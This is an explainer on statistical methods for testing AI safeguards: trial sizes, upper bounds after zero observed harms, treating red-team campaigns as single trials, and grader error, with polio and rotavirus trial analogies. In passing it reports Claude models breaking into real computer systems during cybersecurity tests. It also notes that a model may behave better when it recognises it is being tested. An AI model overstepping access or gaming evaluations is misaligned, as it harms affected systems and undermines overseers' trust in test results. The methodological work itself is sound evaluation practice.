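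Counting each affected user once removes the problem, since users are independent of one another even when a single user's interactions are not. In the example with one heavy user, the count becomes 61 affected users instead of 100 events, and no one person can change it by more than one. This is another reason to use the 28-day outcome defined for the crisis prompt, which counts users. The drawback is that the count would not change if a safeguard cut a user's harmful replies from ten to two.

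If usage is too irregular for any formula, a team can simulate the trial. It draws users from past logs, assigns them to arms at random, removes half of the harmful events in the treated arm to represent a safeguard that halves them, and applies the planned test. The team repeats this several thousand times, and the power is the share of repetitions in which the test detects the effect. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) uses this approach for newsletter experiments and simulates 2,000 trials per condition. Its main conclusion is that the accuracy of the result depends on how realistic the model of user behaviour is, and that building a realistic model was the hard part.

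### Randomising users, conversations or replies

Most online experiments assign users to arms, according to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021). Randomising conversations or single replies instead shrinks the design effect, because each heavy user then contributes to both arms and differences between people largely cancel out.

However, a safeguard can affect a user's later conversations. A user who sees a crisis prompt on Monday may write differently on Tuesday, when the conversation is randomly assigned to the control arm. Suppose that a prompt halves the harm when it is always on, but that this leakage also lowers the control arm's rate by a quarter. The trial then compares 0.75p with 0.5p and finds a reduction of 33% instead of 50%. Detecting it takes 157/p interactions per arm, more than three times the 47/p for a clean comparison. In the worked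 example, this increases the required sample more than the design effect of 1.95 from randomising users would. More traffic would narrow the interval around 33% but would not move the estimate towards 50%.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how a model's replies change what users ask for next. In its example, two models draft emails and a platform counts how often the drafts are usable. The better model drafts routine emails so well that users start bringing it harder ones. It does at least as well as the other model on both kinds of email, but its success rate over two rounds is lower, at 81% against 87%. Similarly, users might tell a more sympathetic chatbot about more suicidal thoughts, giving it more opportunities to reply badly. A trial that randomises users and counts harm per user includes this effect.

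Following the same users for longer helps much less than recruiting more of them. In the worked example, doubling the interactions per user from 20 to 40 reduces the number of users needed by only about a quarter. The gain may be even smaller if users and the AI react to each other. In a simplified mathematical model, Li finds that extra turns improve precision when this feedback is weak but reduce it when the feedback is strong, because small early differences then grow from turn to turn.

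Randomising single replies suits some narrower questions. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) proposes choosing a turn, recording the conversation up to that point and randomising only the next message. This isolates the effect of one message in one context. The same message may help in a cooperative conversation and do nothing in a hostile one. A team testing a filter that blocks a single harmful reply may want to know only the immediate effect. But a crisis prompt is supposed to influence what the person does afterwards, so a team testing one should randomise users.

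An experiment may have to assign whole companies rather than individual users, because colleagues covered by the same business contract must have the same product features. The design effect can then be large even if the correlation within a company is tiny. With 10,000 interactions per company and a correlation of 0.001, it is about 11.

### The cost of unequal arms

A team that expects its safeguard to work will want to keep the control arm small. Kireyev points out that a trial of a refusal policy means deliberately answering risky requests that the system would otherwise refuse. The table shows three ways to divide the traffic in the worked example, each with about 80% power to detect a halving of the harm rate from 5 per 100,000, before adjusting for any design effect.

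| Share of traffic in the control arm | Total interactions | Interactions in the control arm | Expected events, control and treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 million | 0.94 million | 47 and 24 |
| 10% | 6.6 million | 0.66 million | 33 and 149 |
| 90% | 3.8 million | 3.5 million | 173 and 10 |

Shrinking the control arm to 10% multiplies the total traffic by 3.5 but reduces the number of unprotected interactions by only 30%. The safeguard would have prevented about half of the control arm's events, so about 24 preventable events occur with equal arms and 17 with the small control arm. A large service may well accept that trade-off, but a small one would have to run the trial for 3.5 times as long. However large the treated arm becomes, the control arm still needs about 630,000 interactions, because the comparison can't be more precise than the estimate of the control rate.

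Researchers can also enlarge the control group with old data, which makes the comparison more precise but can bias it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* (Qizilbash, Kataria and colleagues, 2023) studied whether an inhaled painkiller damages the liver or kidneys. The researchers expected to recruit 1,250 patients who took the drug, too few to study a rare side effect. To reach 80% power, they planned to add at least 10,000 earlier patients from medical databases, and eventually included 45,112. Confirmed liver problems occurred in 1.6% of patients on the drug and 2.1% of patients who received other painkillers during the same period, a difference well within chance. The rate among the earlier patients was only 0.6%, which made the drug look significantly harmful. The researchers had followed the recent patients through their doctors for 12 weeks but relied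 on existing records for the earlier ones, which may explain the gap.

### The Salk vaccine trial of 1954

The best-known medical trial large enough to study a rare event tested whether Jonas Salk's vaccine prevented polio, which struck about 50 in 100,000 Americans a year in the early 1950s. *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, by the statistician Paul Meier, explains the trial's size by supposing that the vaccine was 50% effective. With 40,000 children per arm, the expected result would be 20 cases in the control arm and 10 in the vaccine arm, a difference that chance could easily produce. The exact test gives a p-value of about 10%. With 100,000 per arm, the expected result would be 50 cases and 25, with a p-value of about 0.5%. The formula 47/p, where p is the polio rate without the vaccine, gives 94,000 children per arm.

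The organisers wanted a larger trial than that. Polio varied greatly from year to year and place to place, so the season might bring few cases. They also expected paralytic polio to be a better outcome to measure than all polio, because doctors could easily confuse mild cases with other illnesses. Only about half of diagnosed cases were paralytic, which lowers the rate to 25 per 100,000, and the formula then gives about 188,000 children per arm.

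The trial gave a full course of injections to each child, with vaccine for 200,745 children and a salt-water placebo for 201,229. Neither the families nor the doctors who diagnosed the cases knew which injections a child had received. *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial* reports 33 cases of paralytic polio in the vaccinated group and 115 in the placebo group, and estimates that the vaccine was 72% effective.

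The choice of outcome mattered as much as the number of children. Counting every reported case of suspected polio gives 82 among vaccinated children and 162 among controls, a reduction of only 49%, because the total includes many illnesses that the vaccine could not prevent. This count has 96 more events than the count of paralytic cases alone, but it is weaker evidence that the vaccine worked, because the difference between the groups is 5.1 standard errors rather than 6.7.

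Randomisation also protected the trial from selection bias. In the areas that used a placebo, children whose families did not take part had 36 paralytic cases per 100,000, against 57 among volunteers who received the placebo. Volunteers tended to be better off, and better-off children were less likely to have acquired immunity in infancy. If researchers had compared vaccinated volunteers with children who did not take part, they would have estimated the vaccine's effectiveness at about 54%. A developer who compares users who switch on a safety feature with those who leave it off faces the same kind of bias, which could make the feature look either more or less effective than it is.

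### The RotaTeq trial

The Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial, which began in 2001, looked for harm that a treatment might cause, whereas the Salk trial measured harm that a treatment prevented. An earlier rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, had left the American market in 1999 after doctors linked it to intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. RotaShield caused about one additional case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Merck had to show that its new vaccine, RotaTeq, did not carry a similar risk.

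Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) describe the design in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. They assumed a background rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year and counted cases within 42 days of each of three doses. Even with 60,000 infants, they expected only eight cases across both arms. Detecting a doubling of the risk with 80% power would have taken about 170,000 infants per arm by the two-arm formula. They therefore settled for a weaker standard, an upper end of the 95% interval for the relative risk no higher than 10. With eight cases, four in each arm would just meet it.

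The trial used the exact test described above, which treats the number of cases in the vaccine arm as a binomial draw from all cases. An independent board learned which arm each confirmed case was in and could stop the trial if the vaccine arm had significantly more. In 10,000 simulated trials for each level of risk, a harmless vaccine met the final standard 94% of the time and triggered a false alarm in the rest. With a vaccine that had RotaShield's pattern of risk, the trial would have stopped 85% to 91% of the time.

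The result after 60,000 infants did not meet the standard, so the trial enrolled 10,000 more, as its plan allowed. Heyse and colleagues estimate that a trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000. In total, 34,035 infants in the vaccine arm and 34,003 in the placebo arm received at least one dose. Within 42 days of a dose, there were six cases in the vaccine arm and five in the placebo arm. The relative risk, adjusted for the trial's design, was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.4.

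This was good evidence against a large risk, but it did not rule out a small one. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reports that later monitoring in the United States found 0.7 to 1.5 additional cases per 100,000 infants vaccinated with RotaTeq. An Australian study estimated 7 per 100,000. At the higher American estimate, the vaccine would have caused half a case in the whole trial, and detecting that increase with the trial's own outcome would take about 10 million infants per arm. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pools 25 trials of several rotavirus vaccines, with 200,594 participants, and does not detect an increase either, with 37 cases in the vaccine groups and 37 in the placebo groups. Similarly, a safeguard trial that finds no difference in a rare side effect, such as users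 abandoning a helpline, could still have missed a small increase.

### Trials that run until enough events have occurred

Planning a trial with a fixed number of interactions requires a good estimate of the base rate. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe assistance with self-harm ran from 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000 replies. If a team planned for a rate of 5 and the true rate was 2.4, a trial with 940,000 interactions per arm would collect about 34 events across both arms instead of 71. Its power to detect a halving of the rate would fall from 80% to about 50%.

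An event-driven trial fixes the number of events and lets the duration vary. To detect a halving of the harm rate, a team could run the trial until it had 72 independent events across both arms. The exact test then detects a reduction if at most 27 of them fall in the treated arm, which happens about 81% of the time if the safeguard halves the harm. Stopping at 71 events would lower the limit to 26 and the power to 76%, so it helps to compare nearby totals before choosing one. If the base rate were half what the team expected, the trial would take twice as long but have the same power.

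The team should count affected users rather than events, because events from the same user are not independent. Whoever tracks the total should not see how it divides between the arms, since stopping when the split looked favourable would produce false positives. Repeated looks at the data are possible but need a stricter significance threshold. The team also needs a maximum duration, because a very rare harm or a very effective safeguard could keep the total below 72 indefinitely.

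*Rotavirus vaccine efficacy up to 2 years of age* describes a trial in Niger in which researchers waited for a target number of severe cases before their main analysis. With 31 cases in the vaccine group and 88 in the placebo group, they estimated that the vaccine prevented 67% of severe cases, with an interval from 50% to 78%. The analysis included 3,508 infants, less than one-hundredth of the number in the Salk comparison, but it had 119 cases, compared with 148 in Salk's. A small trial could collect that many because severe rotavirus disease was common, at 6.4 cases per 100 infants a year in the placebo group.

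## What a test with no observed harm shows

Many tests of AI systems end with no harmful replies. The harm may be very rare, or the test may have been too small to detect it. The upper bound distinguishes these cases because it is the highest harm rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence level. After 30 interactions with no harmful replies, the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 10. After 300,000, it is 1 in 100,000.

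### The rule of three

Suppose that each interaction has the same independent chance p of containing the harm. The chance that n interactions in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

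Statisticians call this the rule of three. "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, is its standard reference. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3, so bounding the rate of harm at 1 in 100,000 takes about 460,000 interactions with no observed harm instead of 300,000.

If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, one test in twenty of this size would observe no harm. The probability that the true rate is lower also depends on what was known before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

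A model that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If its true rate is 1 in 300,000, a third of the limit, a test of 300,000 interactions has a 63% chance of containing at least one event. An 80% chance of seeing no events requires a true rate of about 1 in 1.3 million.

Observing no harm in a test can also be evidence that a safeguard works, provided the developer knows the base rate. At 5 events per 100,000 interactions, a test of 300,000 interactions would produce about 15 events without the safeguard. Observing none puts the upper bound on the expected number at 3, which implies a relative reduction of at least 80%. At a base rate of 1 in 300,000, the same test would produce no events 37% of the time even without a safeguard. Both calculations assume that the earlier base rate is exact and still current.

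### Bounds after one or more events

The exact method for any number of events comes from a 1934 paper by the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson. After k events in n interactions, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k events or fewer falls to 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

The sum runs from i = 0 to k, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i interactions out of n. When k = 0, the equation reduces to the one behind the rule of three. For rare harms, the bound is a fixed number divided by n.

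| Events observed | 95% upper bound | Interactions needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 1.70 million |

These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and its upper end after no events is 3.69/n, so a developer should state which kind it is using.

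The team also has to fix n in advance. Suppose it plans 300,000 interactions but would extend the test to 474,000 after seeing one event, and pass the model if it saw no more. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would then have a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

The sample size, n, is not always obvious either. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and judged that the model had given a more harmful response than a reference refusal on four of them. If each prompt counts as one trial, the two-sided interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The four affected prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful replies, so the rate per reply, which is what users experience, could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

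Prompts that resemble each other cause a similar problem. If a tester wrote 520 prompts as ten variations on each of 52 templates, and the model always treated the ten alike, the test would amount to 52 trials. If no harm appeared, the upper bound on the harm rate would then be 5.6% instead of 0.57%. Real prompt sets fall between these extremes.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

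An upper bound considers one rate at a time. Kaur instead compares two, a higher rate p and an acceptable rate of half that, and calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between them. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate:

LR = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

Multiplying the odds of the higher rate by LR gives the odds after the test. With AdvBench's 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, LR is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, LR is 0.073, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

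Solving for n gives the number of clean, independent prompts needed for each strength of claim.

| Claim after a clean result | Higher rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 95% upper bound is below the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
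| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A test with 299 prompts meets the 95% standard because a model that fails 1% of the time would show no failures in only 5% of such tests. A model that fails half as often would show no failures in 22% of them, so a clean result shifts the odds toward the lower failure rate by a factor of only about 4.5.

Kaur concludes that some harms are too rare for this kind of test. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A slightly larger prompt set would not help much, and Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for such harms. This threshold depends on the assumed number of prompts. If a developer can replay and grade a million recorded conversations, the threshold falls to about 1.4 in a million.

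Whether one harmful reply is more informative than a clean result depends on the rates being compared. Consider a 520-prompt test used to distinguish a harm rate from half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, one harmful reply roughly doubles the odds of that rate, while a clean result lowers them by about 0.3%. The two results are equally informative when the higher rate is 1.33 in 1,000. When it is 1 in 100, a single harmful reply is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced about five. A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean replies can rule out.

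### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to bound a harm rate at 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test with AdvBench would show no harm 59% of the time. The figure is 73% for StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 12% for the largest suite.

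The suites are worse at comparing two models. In simulations with 8,000 repetitions, their power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. The normal approximation gives 16% and 59% for the same one-sided test, and a two-sided test would lower the range to about 9% to 47%. For a harm that occurs in 8% of replies, half of the suites had at least 80% power to detect a halving of the rate.

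The lowest figure in that range, 14.9%, is for XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too much. The highest, 59.3%, is for SafetyBench, a multiple-choice quiz, so neither figure is very relevant to tests for harmful replies. Kaur acknowledges mixing different kinds of test, and the calculation uses only each suite's size. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, is more relevant, and its power was 18.7%, a little below AdvBench's 22.6%.

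### A failed attack campaign counts as one trial

Developers also hire people, or run automated systems, to attack a model. The attacker adapts each attempt to the model's earlier responses, so a hundred attempts are not a hundred independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a different attacker with no information from the first campaign.

One trial can still be strong evidence. Let q1 be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q0 the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. After c independent campaigns have failed, the likelihood ratio is

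LR = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^c

If a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model (q1) and a 10% chance against a safe one (q0), one failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to provide the same evidence if an unsafe model gave harmful replies at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a safe one at 1 in 2,000. If q0 is 85% instead, five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one does when q0 is 10%. If q1 and q0 are equal, a failure provides no evidence, because the attackers were just as likely to fail against an unsafe model. These values are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, but they show that a high success rate does not make an attack method a good test.

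Measuring q1 requires a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harm. A developer could run the same campaign against a version of its model without safety training. If nine out of ten campaigns succeed against the control, the 95% interval for q1 still runs from 55% to nearly 100%. If q1 is 55% and q0 is still 10%, a failed campaign only halves the odds. The estimate from the control may also not apply to the model under test if that model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use. Kaur finds that developers routinely build suitable control models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against these models.

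### Adding a prior

The odds that a model is unsafe, given a test result, depend on the odds before the test. Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on those prior odds and on L, the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Release is justified once the odds that the model is unsafe fall below 1/L.

With L = 100 and harm rates of 1 in 10,000 for an unsafe model and 1 in 20,000 for a safe one, a regulator who starts with even odds needs about 92,000 clean interactions. One who starts at ten to one that the model is unsafe needs about 138,000, and one who starts at ten to one that it is safe needs about 46,000. At a hundred to one that it is safe, the regulator needs no test. The formula shows how the starting odds change the number of interactions required, but it cannot settle which odds are right.

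A fuller Bayesian analysis gives every possible rate a prior weight and updates the weights with the data. The updated weights give an upper limit that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below. The table shows this limit, per 100,000 interactions, after tests with no events. The flat prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. The last two rows start from the flat prior and add a previous model's record.

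| Prior | 10,000 clean interactions | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 30 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Jeffreys | 19 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Flat, plus no events in 100,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Flat, plus 5 events in 100,000 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 0.96 |

The flat prior reproduces the rule of three. After 10,000 interactions with no observed harm, the largest value is eleven times the smallest, and the values in the two lower rows are determined almost entirely by the previous model's record. After a million, the largest is five times the smallest. Reusing that record assumes that the new model behaves like the old one, which is often what the test was meant to check. A developer that uses a prior based on an earlier model should also publish the result under the flat prior.

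### Certification with Hoeffding's inequality

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems in two stages. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, without access to the model's internals. The system passes if the bound is below the acceptable probability.

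Their tool for a whole category of inputs averages a robustness score over a random sample and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

t = √(1.5 / n)

Applied to a simple count of harms, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of 1 in 450 after 300,000 interactions with no observed harm, compared with 1 in 100,000 by the rule of three. A bound of 1 in 100,000 would require 15 billion such interactions. The inequality is this conservative because it holds for any values between 0 and 1, including an even mixture of zeros and ones, which has a variance of 1/4. A rare yes-or-no harm with rate p has a variance of only about p. The Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for such counts and far tighter. Hoeffding's inequality is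 useful for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1.

Levy and Perl calculate each individual score differently. They alter one input at random many times, record the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, and fit a normal distribution to those values. The area of the distribution beyond a threshold is the estimated chance of failure, so the method can give a nonzero estimate even when the sample contains no failures. The estimate depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, where there are few or no data to check it. Levy and Perl test for normality but acknowledge that the assumption does not hold in every domain, and they exclude deliberate attacks.

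In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation regulators also control how engineers write and check the software.

### From the test prompts to real use

These bounds apply only to the kind of interactions that the testers sampled. A million clean replies to single messages would put the upper bound on the failure rate for such messages at 3 in a million, but would put no bound on failures late in long conversations. The GPT-5 models' clean scores on difficult extremism prompts, for instance, did not carry over to live traffic.

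A developer can extend a bound to real use by assuming that no kind of request is more than w times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most w times the rate in the test, and the upper bound after n test requests with no observed harm is 3w/n. With w = 10, a bound of 1 in 100,000 on the test becomes 1 in 10,000 in use. If real users make some kind of request that the test omits, w is infinite and there is no bound.

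Kaur compared two test suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries to measure how far the suites are from ordinary use. On a text-similarity scale, the suites' prompts scored about 0.18 with each other but only about 0.06 with the real queries. The suites' designers wanted to imitate real attacks, and this comparison does not show that the suites are unlike those attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

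In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider confidence interval because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Even the wider interval covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

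### Official guidance and what a report should state

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 recommends that developers consider uncertainty but does not explain how to report zero observed harms. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks as a basis for voluntary practices. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against overgeneralising, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). The choice between the two matters when a test finds no harm, because the usual standard error, √[p(1 − p)/n], is then zero. A developer could therefore follow the recommendation and report a harm rate of 0% with no uncertainty.

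The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists large enough samples and measurements of statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. It calls for developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty and test safeguards under attack. It also calls for evaluators to have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which could serve as a positive control. But it allows purely qualitative risk estimates and sets no confidence level or maximum harm rate.

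The most recent document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends power analysis when choosing a benchmark, but it does not address what a test with no observed harm shows, because it excludes safeguard testing, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results.

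Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None described how strongly the trials depended on one another. For a reader to interpret a zero, a report needs at least the following:

- the definition of the harm, and whether a trial is a reply, a prompt, a conversation or a whole attack campaign
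- the exact number of trials, how the team chose it, and the number of replies per prompt
- the upper bound, its confidence level, and an adjustment for prompts or users that resemble each other
- the source of the interactions, and the assumption that links them to real use
- for attack campaigns, the success rate against a positive control and an estimate of the rate against an acceptably safe model
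- any prior, with the result under a flat prior beside it
- the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and the dates of the test.

The version and dates matter because a clean result goes out of date. A new system prompt or tool can create failures that were impossible during the test, however many clean interactions the team collected. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes that evidence about an AI system should carry an expiry date and lose some or all of its validity when the developer changes something the evidence depends on. Srivastava has not yet tested whether this improves decisions.

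The report also has to explain how the team looked for harm. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) point out in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* that medical studies which search carefully for side effects report more of them than studies which use less focused methods. If a grader recognises only half of the harmful replies, the upper bound on the harm rate after a clean test doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and if it recognises none of them, the result will be clean every time.

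## Labelling harms when most flags are false

A large trial produces far more replies than people can read, so a language model usually does most of the grading. The grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies it leaves unflagged. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and it depends on the base rate of harmful replies as well as on the grader.

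Take a harm that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 interactions, and a grader with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In a million interactions, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,950 | 999,950 |

Only 47.5 of about 1,047 flags are true, a positive predictive value of 4.5%. On a test set where half the replies were harmful, the same grader's positive predictive value would be 99.9%. A developer who validates a grader on such a set can easily overlook the problem.

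### What false flags do to a trial

If a safeguard halves this harm, the true flags fall from 47.5 to about 24 per million interactions, but the 1,000 false flags remain, so the total falls by only about 2%. Putting the two total flag rates into the sample-size formula gives about 29 million interactions per arm, compared with 0.94 million for a perfect grader. The extra traffic averages out random variation in the false flags.

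The table shows how the requirement changes with specificity when sensitivity stays at 95%.

| Specificity | Share of flags that are true | Fall in flags when the harm halves | Interactions per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 282 million |
| 99.9% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 29 million |
| 99.99% | 32% | 16% | 3.8 million |
| 99.999% | 83% | 41% | 1.3 million |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.99 million |

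Sensitivity has much less effect on the size of the trial. A trial whose grader missed half of the harmful replies but never raised a false flag would need only 1.9 million interactions per arm.

Some graders in use are far more specific than 99.9%. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to label the replies in their study, and it flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for unsafe assistance with self-harm. Even if every flag was false, the grader's specificity on that traffic was at least about 99.99%. Many of the roughly 26 flags could still be false. Williams and colleagues describe their published rates as the outputs of validated but possibly imperfect graders.

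Most graders give each reply a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold catches more harm but also produces more false flags. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI described this trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), and wrote that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives.

Whether that is the right choice for a trial depends on how the team uses the flags. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the example grader's sensitivity to 60% and raises its specificity to 99.99%. If the team counts flags without checking them, the stricter threshold reduces the interactions needed per arm from 29 million to 8.5 million. The looser threshold is better if people check every flag and remove the false ones, because the trial then needs 0.99 million interactions per arm instead of 1.6 million.

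### Having people read the flags

Checking the flags is the most effective remedy. With 990,000 interactions in each arm, the example grader would flag about 2,050 replies in total. If reviewers judge all of them correctly, the test needs about 28 million fewer interactions per arm.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirm 95% of the true flags but also 5% of the false ones, they will confirm slightly more false flags than true ones in the control arm. The trial then needs 2.6 million interactions per arm, which is still less than a tenth of the number needed without review.

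OpenAI's figures suggest that reviewers may disagree more often than that on difficult cases. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated more than 1,800 replies to serious mental-health situations agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If each clinician made errors independently, and equally often on good and bad replies, each was right about 82% to 87% of the time. By chance alone, two raters who each called a random 80% of replies undesirable would agree on 68% of them. OpenAI did not publish the share that its clinicians judged undesirable, so it is unclear how far their agreement exceeded chance.

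Many false flags in ordinary traffic should be easier to dismiss than those cases. A team can have three people label each ambiguous reply and take the majority label. If each person is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But people who read a vague definition the same way will make the same errors, and adding more such labellers won't help.

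### Estimating what the grader missed

Reviewers who see only flagged replies never find the harm that the grader missed. They therefore also need to read a random sample of unflagged replies. Let F be the share of all interactions that the grader flags, a the share of flags that reviewers confirm, and b the share of sampled unflagged replies that they find harmful. The estimated harm rate is

F × a + (1 − F) × b

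In the example, the true value of b is 0.25 per 100,000. A sample of 10,000 unflagged replies will almost always contain no harm, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound on b of 30 per 100,000. That bound is six times the base rate and shows only that the grader's sensitivity is at least 14%. If the sample contains one harmful reply, the estimated harm rate rises from about 5 to about 15 per 100,000. Showing that the grader catches at least 80% of the harm would take about 250,000 unflagged replies with no harm among them.

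A check that takes less work is to mix known harmful replies into the traffic and count how many the grader flags. If it flags 190 of 200, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 91% to 98%. This result applies only to harm that resembles the planted replies, which may be more obvious than the harm the grader misses in use.

If the grader misses the same share of harms in both arms of a trial, the estimated relative reduction is still correct, but the estimated absolute reduction is too small.

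*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

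Finding all four is weak evidence of high sensitivity. A search that caught half of such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew of these four when it widened the search. The original failure was also unrelated to how well the grader read transcripts, because the grader never received the relevant ones.

### Correcting the rate with a formula

A team that knows its grader's error rates can correct the flag rate without reading every flag. If p is the true harm rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the expected flag rate is

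F = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

p = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, F is 104.745 per 100,000, and the formula returns the true rate of 5 per 100,000. But the estimate is extremely sensitive to the assumed specificity. If the team assumes a specificity of 99.91% instead of 99.90%, the estimate triples to 15.5 per 100,000. If it assumes 99.89%, the estimate is −5.5, which is impossible.

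Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt this correction to language-model graders and give its variance:

Var(p) ≈ [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of interactions that the model grades. People have labelled m₀ harmless replies to measure the grader's specificity and m₁ harmful ones to measure its sensitivity. For a rare harm, the term with m₀ limits precision the most. Reducing the standard error to 1 per 100,000 in the example would take about 11 million harmless replies with human labels, even if the model graded unlimited traffic. People could reach the same precision without the grader by labelling 500,000 random replies.

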